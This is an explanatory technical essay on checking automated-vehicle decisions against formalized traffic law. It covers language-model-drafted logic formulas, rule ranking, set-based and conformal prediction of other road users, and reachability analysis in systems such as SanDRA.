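Some laws are deliberately vague so that they can cover situations nobody foresaw, but applying them takes knowledge of the physical and social world. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts drivers' duties, such as driving with "due care and attention", with the precise technical standards for manufacturers. Other duties assume a human driver. The British Highway Code includes an instruction to use mirrors, which a car with rear-facing sensors may not need. Drivers must also make sure that children wear seat belts, a duty that must be reassigned when there is no driver.

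Software can handle exceptions to a rule if it can detect when they apply. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) examines the German rule that drivers keep to the right. In built-up areas, drivers on roads with several marked lanes may choose their lane freely, and a map can show where this applies. Another exception depends on traffic density, but there was no value for it that an automated vehicle could use. Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose their own values for similar terms. In their formulas, the ego vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less.

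An officer's signals can override the ordinary rules. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the traffic law of Virginia, where drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle unless an officer directs otherwise. Its formula represents this exception with one predicate, officer_directing_traffic. The predicate is simple to write but much harder to compute, because the car's perception software would have to recognize that a person in the road is an officer and interpret the gesture.

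The formulas also need to change with place and date. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that speed limits can differ between cities in the same country and that amended laws take effect on particular dates. For Chinese motorways, the formula in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) requires a gap of 100 metres above 100 km/h and 50 metres at lower speeds. At 72 km/h, the 50-metre gap is more than twice the 21.3 metres in the German example. The Chinese formula needs no assumptions about braking, but it is crude. The required gap doubles at 100 km/h, and taken literally, the formula requires 50 metres even in a traffic jam.

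### When rules conflict

R_G1 and R_G2 can conflict. Suppose the ego vehicle still has a safe distance but can keep it only by braking much harder than the car ahead. Braking that hard violates R_G2, but otherwise the vehicle will soon violate R_G1. The exception by Maierhofer and colleagues does not help, because it permits hard braking only after the ego vehicle has lost its safe distance. The same conflict ruled out the last proposal at the German junction described earlier. A court might well accept keeping a safe distance as a reason to brake, so the conflict may lie in the formulas rather than the law.

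Engineers could write an exception for every such case, but Halder and colleagues point out that the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A common alternative is to rank the rules. In an example from Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, keeping clear of pedestrians matters most, followed by staying in lane and then obeying the speed limit. A *rulebook* is a ranking that can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. This spares engineers some arbitrary choices, but a planner may find several paths and have no way to choose between them.

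*Minimum-violation planning* looks for the path that breaks the rules least according to their ranking. Halder and colleagues put all the rules in a single order. The path with the smaller violation of the top rule is better, and the next rule matters only if two paths are equal on the first. In their example, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Hitting it is worst, because avoiding collisions has the highest priority. The best path leaves the lane, passes the car and returns, while some other collision-free paths pass the car but never return.

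A simpler method would multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. But enough small improvements on minor rules can then outweigh a violation of a major one, and weights that work in one situation may fail in another. Comparing rule by rule avoids this but usually takes more computation. Halder and colleagues reduce the computation by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combining the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits.

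Suppose there are three rules with four levels each, from 0 to 3. A path with levels 0, 1 and 3 scores 0×16 + 1×4 + 3 = 7, and one with levels 0, 2 and 0 scores 8. The first path is preferred because it does better on the second rule, however badly it does on the third. An ordinary solver can minimize this score. Rounding to whole levels loses small differences, but it also prevents a negligible difference on a major rule from deciding the outcome.

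A minimum-violation planner can return a path even when every available path breaks some rule. SanDRA's checker requires all the rules at once. It could also use a ranking, dropping the least important rule and testing again, as long as it never drops collision avoidance. The planner by Halder and colleagues searches by sampling candidate paths, which generally cannot prove that no better path exists.

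### Formulas drafted by language models

Experts need a long time to write formulas by hand and have to revise them whenever the law changes. TR2MTL, a 2024 system, used a language model to translate traffic rules into MTL step by step, guided by examples in the prompt.

NEUROSTAR, the system by Saha and colleagues, writes several LTLf formulas for the same rule and compares them. It runs two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, at two settings each to get four candidates. A program then converts each candidate into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The program compares the automata to find traces that one formula accepts and another rejects. A language model judges which formula is right about each trace, and the models that wrote the candidates revise them until they agree.

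NEUROSTAR produced a formula equivalent to the reference formula for 87.8% of a set of robot instructions averaging nine words, compared with 86.2% for ordinary prompting with five examples. After the researchers removed instructions with ambiguous timing, the figures rose to 96.4% and 93.4%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the language models, and comparing automata adds a few percentage points at most.

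Real traffic law is much harder to write in logic. Saha and colleagues used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. The four initial candidate formulas had the same meaning for 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the robot instructions. These sections had no reference formulas, so the test was limited. For each final formula, the researchers took one of the shortest traces that violated it and asked human raters whether that trace also broke the law. Of the 106 formulas tested, 89 (83.9%) passed.

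A formula that fails this test is wrong, but one that passes may also be wrong, because the test uses only one trace and never checks what the formula allows. In the paper's main example, the law on emergency vehicles, the formula requires the ego vehicle to stop at the edge of the road "eventually" and to stay there until the emergency vehicle has passed. But "eventually" sets no deadline. A car could ignore an approaching ambulance and park at the roadside ten minutes after the ambulance has passed, and its trace would satisfy the formula.

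Saha and colleagues identify missing predicates as the main limitation. A language model had drafted a list of 352 predicates for the whole traffic code, and the generators had to use that list. The law on aggressive driving describes several kinds of behaviour, such as speeding and following too closely, but its formula is only G(¬ego_aggressive_driving), and the predicate that stands for all of these behaviours is undefined. The formulas also often left out distances and speeds, and a checker could make little use of a safe-distance rule without its numbers.

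Errors can also come from choosing the wrong provision. Jian and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to label 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law with the driving situations each applies to. Without special training, the model found 95.6% of the correct labels, but only 19.3% of the labels it assigned were correct. For example, it often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to junctions, even when the text didn't limit them to junctions. Training the model to link legal text to a structured list of situations raised the share of assigned labels that were correct to 76.3%, and the model still found 95.3% of the correct labels. Larger models may do better without such training.

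### A correct proof of the wrong formula

A checker can prove that a path satisfies a formula, but it cannot prove that the formula expresses the law. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle cannot be held responsible for a collision if it provably always satisfies the formalized traffic rules. This argument works only if the formula agrees with the statute, because a court applies the statute.

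They can disagree because of a single symbol. In the paper by Maierhofer and colleagues, the printed definition of unnecessary braking reads "if the vehicle is braking, then …". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this definition classes every car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily, and R_G2 forbids driving at a steady speed. The intended word was presumably "and". The software must have used something closer to the intended meaning, since 94.93% of the recorded vehicles complied.

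Wrong numbers are more dangerous because the formula looks right. Suppose a checker requires the 7-metre gap calculated above, but the road is wet and the ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s². If the leader brakes at the maximum rate in the formula, the ego vehicle will hit it, even though the proof that it kept its "safe distance" contains no mistake.

Testing formulas on recorded traffic can reveal some of these errors. A formula that almost every driver violates, such as one that bans steady speed, is probably wrong. A formula that is too lenient is harder to detect, because careful drivers satisfy it anyway and the high compliance rate makes it look correct. Detecting it requires constructing traces that clearly break the law and checking that the formula rejects them.

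## Predicting what other road users may do

Rules such as "keep a safe distance from the car ahead" and "avoid collisions" depend on where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The checker therefore tests each proposed decision against a prediction of how they will move. If one of them does something the prediction left out, the proof no longer applies.

### One expected path or every permitted path

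A *most-likely prediction* gives each road user a single future path. It can come from a neural network trained on recorded traffic or from a much simpler method. Lin and colleagues assumed in their motorway simulations that every other vehicle would keep its current velocity. In their tests on recorded city traffic, they gave the checker the paths the other vehicles actually took. The high safe@k scores in those tests therefore depend on perfect predictions, which are not available to a car in real traffic.

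Predicting a single path for each road user leaves the ego vehicle plenty of room and is often roughly right, but it does not cover the driver ahead suddenly braking. One remedy is to predict many paths and give each a probability. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, object that this gives a collision probability but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free.

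The probability of a collision would also have to be around 10⁻¹⁰ over five seconds for automated cars to drive more safely than people, according to Koschi and Althoff in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*. They note that such small probabilities are hard to verify. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30 billion five-second stretches without a collision, or nearly 5,000 years on the road.

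A *set-based prediction* gives the whole region that another road user could occupy under stated limits on its behaviour. If the ego vehicle's path never touches that region, the two cannot collide as long as the other road user stays within the limits. Because the limits are stated explicitly, anyone can read and dispute them.

### Building the region for one car

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, first use physics to limit where a car could be. A car travelling at 10 m/s will be 10 metres further on after one second if it keeps the same speed and direction. They assume that it can speed up, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s², so it could be up to 4 metres from that point in any direction. In general, a car with maximum acceleration *a* could be anywhere in a disc of radius ½at² around its constant-velocity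 position after *t* seconds. The software enlarges this disc to allow for the size of the car and for measurement errors in its position, speed and direction. Limited engine power lowers the maximum forward acceleration, to 2.8 m/s² at 20 m/s under their default settings.

The disc soon extends over pavements and buildings, so the next step takes the road layout into account. The software takes the possible routes from a map and works out how far the car could get along each one. It measures this distance along the inside of every bend, which is the shortest way through, so that no real car can get further than predicted.

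Traffic rules, mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, then remove more of the region. Koschi and Althoff assume that other drivers do not reverse, use lanes meant for oncoming traffic or enter a junction while someone else has priority. They allow for some speeding by setting the maximum speed at 1.2 times the limit.

The software computes a separate region for each group of these limits and keeps only the area where the regions overlap. Each region ignores the other limits, so it is too large, but it contains everything the car could do, and so does the overlap. For the same reason, if engineers forget a rule for other drivers, the predicted region is larger than necessary and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously, whereas the checker lets the ego vehicle break the law if they forget one of its own rules.

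The regions also have to cover whole time intervals. A car at 20 m/s moves 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so it could pass through the ego vehicle's path between two steps without occupying it at either one.

### When a driver breaks the rules

Some drivers break the rules that the prediction relies on. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a software tool for set-based prediction from the Technical University of Munich, stops applying an assumption to a road user as soon as it detects that they have violated it. This enlarges the predicted region for that road user only.

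Koschi and Althoff tested the method on public roads in March 2019, with four drives in a BMW along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. The table shows how they adjust the main assumptions about motor vehicles and the share of about 91,000 predictions that needed each adjustment.

| Assumption | Response to a violation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates or brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Raise the limit to the measured value plus 0.5 m/s² | 0.03% |
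| Drives at up to 1.2 times the speed limit | Raise the factor to the measured one plus 0.1 | 0.21% |
| Does not reverse | Allow reversing | 2.01% |
| Stays on the road, in lanes for its direction | Allow oncoming lanes, then any position | 2.27% |

Most of these adjustments came from measurement errors or gaps in the map rather than bad driving. For cyclists, the software dropped the assumption about staying on the road in 31% of predictions. One such cyclist contributed to one of the few situations in which the researchers found no safe path. The map had no lane for the cyclist, so the software limited only the cyclist's acceleration when predicting where they might go. The software also lacked information about priority, so it treated an oncoming car as able to cut across the ego vehicle's lane.

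The BMW computed the predictions while driving, taking about 10 milliseconds per planning cycle to predict two seconds ahead. The researchers planned the safe paths afterwards from the recordings, because the authorities had not yet approved the system to control the car. The test therefore shows that safe paths usually existed in real traffic, but not how other drivers would have reacted to a car taking those paths.

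A weakness of this approach is that the region grows only after the violation is visible. A driver about to run a red light looks like any other driver until the car fails to slow down. By then, the ego vehicle may already have entered the junction on the assumption that the other car would stop.

### How quickly the region grows

In SanDRA, Lin and colleagues cap the acceleration of other vehicles at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The table shows how far a vehicle could be from its constant-velocity position under each acceleration limit, before speed limits and other rules reduce the distance.

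| Time ahead | At most 8 m/s² | At most 12 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 m | 6 m |
| 1.6 seconds | 10 m | 15 m |
| 3 seconds | 36 m | 54 m |

If only acceleration is limited, the distance a car can deviate from its constant-velocity position grows with the square of time, so doubling the prediction horizon quadruples it. Limits on speed and reversing make the possible region much smaller over longer horizons. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s in a street with a 50 km/h limit, and the prediction caps its speed at 60 km/h. With an acceleration limit of 12 m/s², the car reaches the cap after about half a second. After 3 seconds it can be at most 18 metres ahead of its constant-velocity position, instead of 54. Since it cannot reverse, it also cannot be further back than the point where full braking would stop it. Its centre must therefore be between 4 and 48 metres ahead of where it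 is now. After 1.6 seconds, the range is 4 to 25 metres.

This growth probably explains why Lin and colleagues used a shorter horizon for set-based prediction in their motorway simulations. They checked 8 steps of 0.2 seconds (1.6 seconds) with set-based prediction and 15 steps (3 seconds) with most-likely prediction. Sets can be used with a longer horizon, and Koschi and Althoff used 3 seconds on public roads with the lower acceleration limit. But a shorter horizon leaves more room for the ego vehicle.

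The drawback is that the check covers less time. A car braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² is still moving at about 10 m/s after 1.6 seconds, so showing that a path is safe for that long does not prove that the car can stop in time. Beyond the checked period, SanDRA relies on its fallback manoeuvre.

*Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* recommends planning over two horizons in parallel. Ordinary predictions guide the long-term plan, and set-based predictions guarantee the safety of its first few seconds. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describe a driving system with a similar pairing. Its model of the surroundings includes a predicted path and a worst-case region for another vehicle, and an intended path and a fail-safe path for the ego vehicle.

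### Sets for collisions, single paths for rules

SanDRA uses both kinds of prediction in the same check. It uses the sets to determine which positions the ego vehicle must avoid, and the most-likely paths to check whether the vehicle obeys the traffic rules. Lin and colleagues explain that the sets are necessary for safety, while the most-likely paths mainly capture interactions between road users.

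Checking the rules against the sets would also make some rules almost impossible to satisfy. In the earlier safe-distance example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle needs a gap of 21.3 metres. Suppose the gap is 25 metres. If the leader keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can keep its own speed and obey the rule. But the set also includes the case where the leader brakes at 12 m/s² from the start. After 1.6 seconds, the leader would have almost stopped and the gap would be about 10 metres, but the formula would require 41. The ego vehicle could obey the safe-distance rule in every case only by braking hard immediately, which the rule against abrupt braking forbids. The safe distance already allows for a sudden stop by the leader, so this check would count the same stop twice.

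Using single paths avoids this problem but weakens the claim of legal safety, which Lin and colleagues define as the ego vehicle being unable to cause any traffic-rule violation. For a rule that involves other vehicles, the check proves only that the ego vehicle will comply if those vehicles move as predicted. Suppose the leader in the example is predicted to keep its speed but brakes at a moderate 3 m/s². If the ego vehicle follows the plan that the checker approved, the gap after 1.6 seconds will be 21 metres, which violates the required distance of 30 metres.

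SanDRA replans often enough that it would normally detect the braking and slow down before losing the safe distance, but the proof does not cover that correction. The collision check is stronger because it includes the braking vehicle ahead from the start. In SanDRA's simulations, only the versions with set-based prediction avoided every collision.

The choice of prediction makes no difference for rules that concern only the ego vehicle, such as a posted speed limit. The legal claim is therefore strongest for these rules and weakest for rules about distance and priority.

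### Cars behind and pedestrians ahead

A car behind the ego vehicle is a problem for set-based prediction because it could always accelerate. A follower 10 metres back, starting at the same speed and accelerating at 8 m/s², could reach the ego vehicle's rear bumper in about 1.6 seconds. If the prediction included this possibility, the checker would reject almost any steady driving in traffic.

Koschi and Althoff solve this with another traffic rule, which requires other drivers to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. They remove from each follower's region everything ahead of the ego vehicle's current rear bumper. A follower may drive only up to where that bumper is now, which leaves the ego vehicle free to make an emergency stop. A car changing lanes may enter in front of the ego vehicle only if it leaves enough room for the ego vehicle to react within one second and brake.

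The software subtracts this area, so making it too large would erase places where another car could legally be. Koschi and Althoff therefore use the smallest safe distance consistent with the range of possible speeds. A driver can still ram the ego vehicle from behind, but Koschi and Althoff do not count this as a collision that the ego vehicle caused.

Pedestrians are slower than cars but less predictable, and they often ignore traffic rules. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, assumes at first that pedestrians stay on the pavement and use crossings only when they have priority. The prediction extends onto the road if a pedestrian can no longer stop before the kerb. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and an assumed braking rate of 0.6 m/s², stopping takes 1.6 metres, so the software treats anyone walking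 towards the kerb from less than that distance as someone who may step out. If the pedestrian is too fast to stop near the edge or has already gone further into the road, the software adds a two-metre-wide strip straight across the road to the prediction.

The researchers tested the physical part of the prediction on recordings of 11 pedestrians, and every recorded position over the next two seconds fell inside the predicted regions. However, the measured speeds were uncertain by up to 1.5 m/s, which alone can widen a region by 3 metres in two seconds, while the acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² adds only 1.2 metres. The regions may therefore have contained every position more because of the generous error margins than because of the acceleration limit.

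Later results suggest that the limit was too low. Koschi and Althoff raised it to 1 m/s² for their drives near Munich, and pedestrians still exceeded it in 6.9% of about 15,650 predictions. Some of these cases were probably measurement errors. But a child who starts to run can accelerate faster than 1 m/s², and the region would widen only afterward. The software can switch off the rules in advance for a child playing at the roadside, but only if something else in the car detects the danger.

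### Road users the car cannot see

A parked van can hide a cyclist, and every sensor has a maximum range. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) extended set-based prediction to road users that sensors cannot detect. Koschi and Althoff developed the idea further by placing *phantom* road users along the edge of the visible area and predicting their movements as if they were real.

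What kind of phantom they place depends on where the edge lies:

- Where the ego vehicle's own lane disappears from view ahead, the phantom is a stationary vehicle, because a stopped car may be waiting just out of sight.
- On a road that crosses the ego vehicle's route, it is a vehicle or cyclist moving at any speed up to the assumed maximum.
- On a pavement or crossing, it is a pedestrian who may be walking in any direction.

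The software ignores phantoms whose routes cannot meet the ego vehicle's and removes a phantom if a closer one already accounts for the same danger. At a simulated Munich junction with a sensor range of 33 metres, the method still created 3 moving vehicles, 2 cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. The drives on public roads tested this part less thoroughly, because the researchers gave the software a fixed rectangular field of view and left out anything hidden behind other vehicles.

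Planning for worst-case phantoms can make a car drive very slowly. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that worst-case assumptions can cause deadlocks in dense traffic, or even create danger because other drivers do not expect the car's behaviour. Human drivers also slow down for hidden hazards, but they use experience to judge which ones are likely.

The ego vehicle can rule out some possible hidden vehicles by remembering what it saw. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* proposes tracking the visible area over time. Suppose the ego vehicle saw that a 40-metre stretch of side road was empty, and one second later a van blocks the view. Any car now in that stretch must have entered during that second. If cars there travel at no more than 60 km/h, it can be at most 17 metres from the end where it entered, so the middle is still empty. The ego vehicle can therefore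 drive less cautiously without any new assumptions about how people drive.

### When others react to the ego vehicle

The method described so far predicts each road user separately, which can produce impossible combinations. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* gives the example of an ego vehicle that wants to overtake while two cars approach in the oncoming lane. The rear car is faster, so its predicted region extends beyond the front car's, as if the rear car could drive through the front one. The paper's algorithm removes the impossible part, and the checker can then approve the overtaking manoeuvre. The algorithm applies only to roads with one lane in each direction, because on wider roads the rear car could change lanes.

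It is harder to account for the ego vehicle's ability to see what the others do and respond. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) describes an automated car that is about to pass a slower vehicle in the next lane. The slower vehicle might change lanes, so within a few seconds the region it could occupy fills both lanes, and the automated car has to stay behind. But the slower vehicle can't block both lanes at once, so one will stay open whichever it chooses.

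Da proposes checking a *strategy*, which assigns a path to each future on a list of possible ones, instead of a single path. Each path only has to avoid collisions in its own future. Two paths must be identical until the car has had time to tell their futures apart, including sensor delay, so that it never acts on information it does not have yet. A car that follows such a strategy provably avoids collisions as long as one of the listed futures occurs and its sensors keep working. If the sensors fail partway through, the car may no longer have a safe path, so Da still recommends a fallback that does not depend on new observations.

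*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the interaction as a game in which the other driver always makes the worst possible move and the ego vehicle makes its best response. The method computes in advance every relative position and speed from which the ego vehicle could not avoid a collision, and the controller tries to keep out of those states. The calculation covers one other vehicle at a time, so the best response to one car may lead towards another. When no control command satisfies all the constraints, the software allows violations but penalises them heavily, and safety is no longer guaranteed.

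None of these methods assumes that other drivers will cooperate. People often merge into heavy traffic by edging forward until someone makes room, but a checker that has to allow for the possibility that no one will make room keeps the car waiting until there is already a gap.

### Choosing reasonable limits

Every set-based prediction depends on values that people choose. For pedestrians, the Munich researchers raised the acceleration limit from 0.6 to 1 m/s² and used 2 m/s² in a car park test. The right value depends on what counts as normal behaviour, which cannot be determined from physics alone.

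IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out which assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users must be considered in a safety model for automated driving. They include how hard a vehicle ahead might brake and how long another driver might take to respond. Reasonably foreseeable behaviour excludes some physically possible acts, because a model that allowed for all of them could not let the car move.

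The standard lists the quantities that need limits but does not set the limits, so two manufacturers can both follow it and disagree about whether the same gap is safe. Its main benefit is that regulators can ask for a specific list of numbers and compare them with data on how people drive.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses data to size a region around the predicted path so that it contains the true path with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The region covers more than a single path but less than a set that covers all permitted behaviour. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network.

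Suppose a predictor gives a single path for each car. Engineers collect *n* past cases that they did not use for training and record the largest distance between the predicted and true paths in each case. If the acceptable probability of failure is α, they sort these errors from smallest to largest and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest error. If this error is 2.4 metres, they draw a circle of radius 2.4 metres around each point of the next predicted path. The true path then stays inside the circles with at least 90% probability.

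The region is often smaller than a worst-case set, because few drivers brake as hard as they can. But smaller failure probabilities require more data. For α = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 cases, and for the 10⁻¹⁰ mentioned above, about ten billion. The failure probability also applies to each prediction separately. With ten road users who behave independently and a 90% region for each, all ten stay inside their regions only about 35% of the time, so engineers have to calibrate for the whole group.

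The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the new case and the past cases would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new case must come from the same conditions as the past ones. Driving can violate exchangeability in several ways. A car calibrated in summer may later drive in snow. Consecutive video frames from one drive are nearly identical, so a thousand frames may contain little more information than a few separate events. If the checker changes how the ego vehicle drives, other people will react differently from those in the calibration data.

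Even when exchangeability holds, the basic guarantee holds only on average over all cases. A 90% region could be right almost every time on quiet roads and wrong half the time at busy junctions.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, where they used a related method to calibrate a model's judgment of whether a planned path was safe, rather than a region around another car. In simulation, the uncalibrated Qwen model flagged only 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision. They aimed for 90%, but with a single threshold for safe and unsafe paths, the system flagged 70.9%, because most of the calibration examples were safe. Separate thresholds raised this to 89.6%, but the system then also flagged 51.8% of the safe paths.

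Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in their experiments. Their 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated drives. The test scenarios were new but came from the same three families as the calibration scenarios (sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls), so the 89.6% is weak evidence of how the system would handle other hazards.

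## Computing whether a safe, lawful way through exists

The checker now has a formula for the proposal and the traffic rules, and a predicted region for every other road user. It must determine whether the ego vehicle can satisfy the formula and stay out of those regions until the end of the horizon. The vehicle could take infinitely many paths, so trying them one at a time may never show whether a suitable one exists. If a planner samples a thousand paths and finds them all blocked, an open one may still lie between them. *Reachability analysis* considers all the paths together by computing the states they could lead to.

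### Forbidden states and reachable sets

For this computation, SanDRA treats the ego vehicle as a moving point. Its *state* consists of four numbers: position and speed along the road, and position and speed across it. A state is *forbidden* at step k if the ego vehicle would overlap another road user's predicted region. Lin and colleagues write this as

X_k^F = {x : occ(x) ∩ O_k ≠ ∅}

where occ(x) is the area the ego vehicle covers in state x, and O_k is the area that others are predicted to occupy at step k.

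The *exact reachable set* at step k contains every state the ego vehicle could be in at that step while following a path that stays within the vehicle model's speed and acceleration limits, avoids the forbidden states, and satisfies the specification.

As printed, the definition by Lin and colleagues requires only the part of the path up to step k to satisfy the specification. Taken literally, this would rule out every lane change, because the ego vehicle is still in its original lane at step 0, so the formula for LEFT-LANE would be false and the set would be empty. *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) requires the whole path up to the horizon to satisfy the formula. Lin and colleagues presumably intended the same, since SanDRA builds on that paper's algorithm.

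No efficient method can compute the exact set, even if avoiding collisions is the only requirement, because obstacles cut it into irregular shapes. The software therefore computes an *overapproximation*, a simpler set that contains the exact set and possibly more. A proposal passes if this larger set is non-empty at every step of the horizon.

### Moving the set forward

The basic algorithm comes from Söntges and Althoff, in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*. It stores the reachable set as a collection of pieces. Each piece combines two polygons, one for the possible positions and speeds along the road and one for those across it. Lercher and Althoff added temporal logic, which gives the following loop:

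1. Move every piece forward by one time step, using the full range of permitted accelerations.
2. Cut away the states that overlap a predicted region.
3. Discard the states that can no longer satisfy the formula.
4. Merge the remaining pieces into fewer, simpler ones, and repeat.

If nothing remains at some step, the checker rejects the proposal.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the proposal is to decelerate and stay in the lane. Under SanDRA's limits, the acceleration *a* lies between −6 and −0.2 m/s². To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a one-second step with constant acceleration, although SanDRA's steps last between 0.04 and 0.2 seconds. After one second, the front bumper has moved forward by 10 + *a*/2 metres, which is between 7.0 and 9.9 metres, and the speed is between 4.0 and 9.8 m/s.

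If the car ahead could occupy any position from 9 metres onward, the checker removes the last 0.9 metres and keeps the positions from 7.0 to 9.0 metres. This also rules out speeds above 8.0 m/s, because the ego vehicle has to brake at 2 m/s² or more to stay within 9 metres.

Some of the remaining states are *inevitable collision states*, from which no steering or braking can prevent a crash. Suppose the car ahead is creeping forward, and after two seconds the occupied region starts at 12 metres. An ego vehicle that was at 9.0 metres after one second, travelling at 8.0 m/s, would reach 14 metres even under full braking. Only the states up to about 8.3 metres leave enough room. Söntges and Althoff use the constraints at later steps to identify and remove inevitable collision states early, although their method does not find all of them.

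The checker therefore has to continue to the end of the horizon. If a stationary obstacle were 8 metres ahead, positions from 7.0 to 8.0 metres would remain possible after the first step. None would remain after the second, because the ego vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to stop. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, where a move can pass a local safety check and still lead to a dead end.

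### Checking the formula along the way

A collision depends on a single state, but a temporal formula can depend on the whole path. *Model checking* is the automatic testing of a system against such a formula. Lercher and Althoff first convert the formula into an automaton, as NEUROSTAR does when it compares formulas. The automaton switches between a small number of modes according to which predicates are true at each step, and it accepts a path that ends in a final mode.

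The automaton for FOLLOW-LANE needs only one mode. It stays in that mode while the ego vehicle is in its lane and gets stuck if the vehicle leaves the lane. The automaton for STOP needs two modes, "moving" and "standing", and only "standing" is final.

The algorithm labels each piece of the reachable set with the modes the automaton could be in. After moving a piece forward in time, it keeps only the states that allow the automaton to continue. For FOLLOW-LANE, it discards any part of the piece that lies outside the lane. At the last step, it deletes every piece without a final mode, then works backwards and deletes earlier pieces that lead only to deleted ones. For STOP, this leaves only the states from which the vehicle can still stop in time.

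An earlier method from the same research group computed everything the vehicle could physically reach and tested the formula afterwards. Lercher and Althoff compared it with their new method at a junction where the ego vehicle had to give way. The earlier method computed paths into the junction and only later rejected them for breaking the rule, while the new one discarded them along the way. The new method needed 23 pieces instead of 163 and took 12 milliseconds instead of 185.

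The new method was also fast on recorded traffic. In 125 motorway scenes in which vehicles joined from a slip road, with a horizon of 2.4 seconds, it finished within 70 milliseconds three quarters of the time. The slowest scene took 332 milliseconds, which would be too long for a system that decides every 200 milliseconds, as SanDRA does in its motorway simulations.

### Why a non-empty set is not a proof

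The checker simplifies the movements of both the ego vehicle and other road users. As a result, it may reject a safe proposal if it makes another car's region too large, or accept an unsafe one if it makes the ego vehicle's reachable set too large.

| Simplification | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Other road users' regions are larger than necessary | Rejecting a safe proposal |
| A disc that fits inside the ego vehicle's outline stands for the whole vehicle | Accepting a gap that is too short |
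| The ego vehicle is a point that can accelerate independently in both directions | Accepting a movement that no car can make |
| Simpler shapes replace the exact pieces of the set | Accepting states that the vehicle cannot reach |

The disc makes colliding states easier to remove, and Lercher and Althoff use it in their prototype. On a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, it leaves 1.35 metres uncovered at each end. A state can therefore remain in the set even if the car's bonnet would be inside another vehicle.

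If the overapproximation is empty, no compliant path exists within the model, because the exact set inside the overapproximation must be empty too. If it is not empty, a path may or may not exist, since the simplifications may have added all the remaining states. Söntges and Althoff explain in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* that proving a path exists would require an *underapproximation*, a set that contains only states the vehicle can certainly reach.

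In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff use reachable sets to calculate a time after which no evasive manoeuvre exists. They designed their method for driver assistance systems, which should take over only when necessary, and an empty reachable set is the evidence such a system needs. SanDRA uses the same kind of computation for the opposite purpose, accepting a proposal when the set is not empty.

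SanDRA's point model allows movements that a real car cannot make. It can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s² at any speed, so a stationary vehicle could slide 2 metres sideways in one second. A real car has to drive forward with its wheels turned, and its sideways acceleration at speed v on a bend of radius r is v²/r. At 2 m/s (7 km/h) and a radius of 5.5 metres, roughly the tightest turn an ordinary car can make, this is only 0.7 m/s², and the car moves less than 0.4 metres sideways in a second. If the ego vehicle is crawling just behind a parked van, the checker may therefore find room for a lane change that would drive the car into the van's rear corner.

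This error disappears above about 17 km/h, where steering can produce the full 4 m/s². At higher speeds, the model may assume too much grip, because it allows the vehicle to brake at 6 m/s² and swerve at 4 m/s² at the same time. The combined acceleration is 7.2 m/s², which may be impossible on a wet road.

An empty set also proves that there is no way through only if the car can't exceed the vehicle model's limits. Many cars can brake harder than 6 m/s² on a dry road, so SanDRA may miss a way through that such a car could take. Lercher and Althoff allow 11.5 m/s² along the road, which covers ordinary cars but makes the set larger and a non-empty result less informative. With set-based prediction, an empty set means only that no single path is safe against everything the other road users might do, so a collision may still be unlikely.

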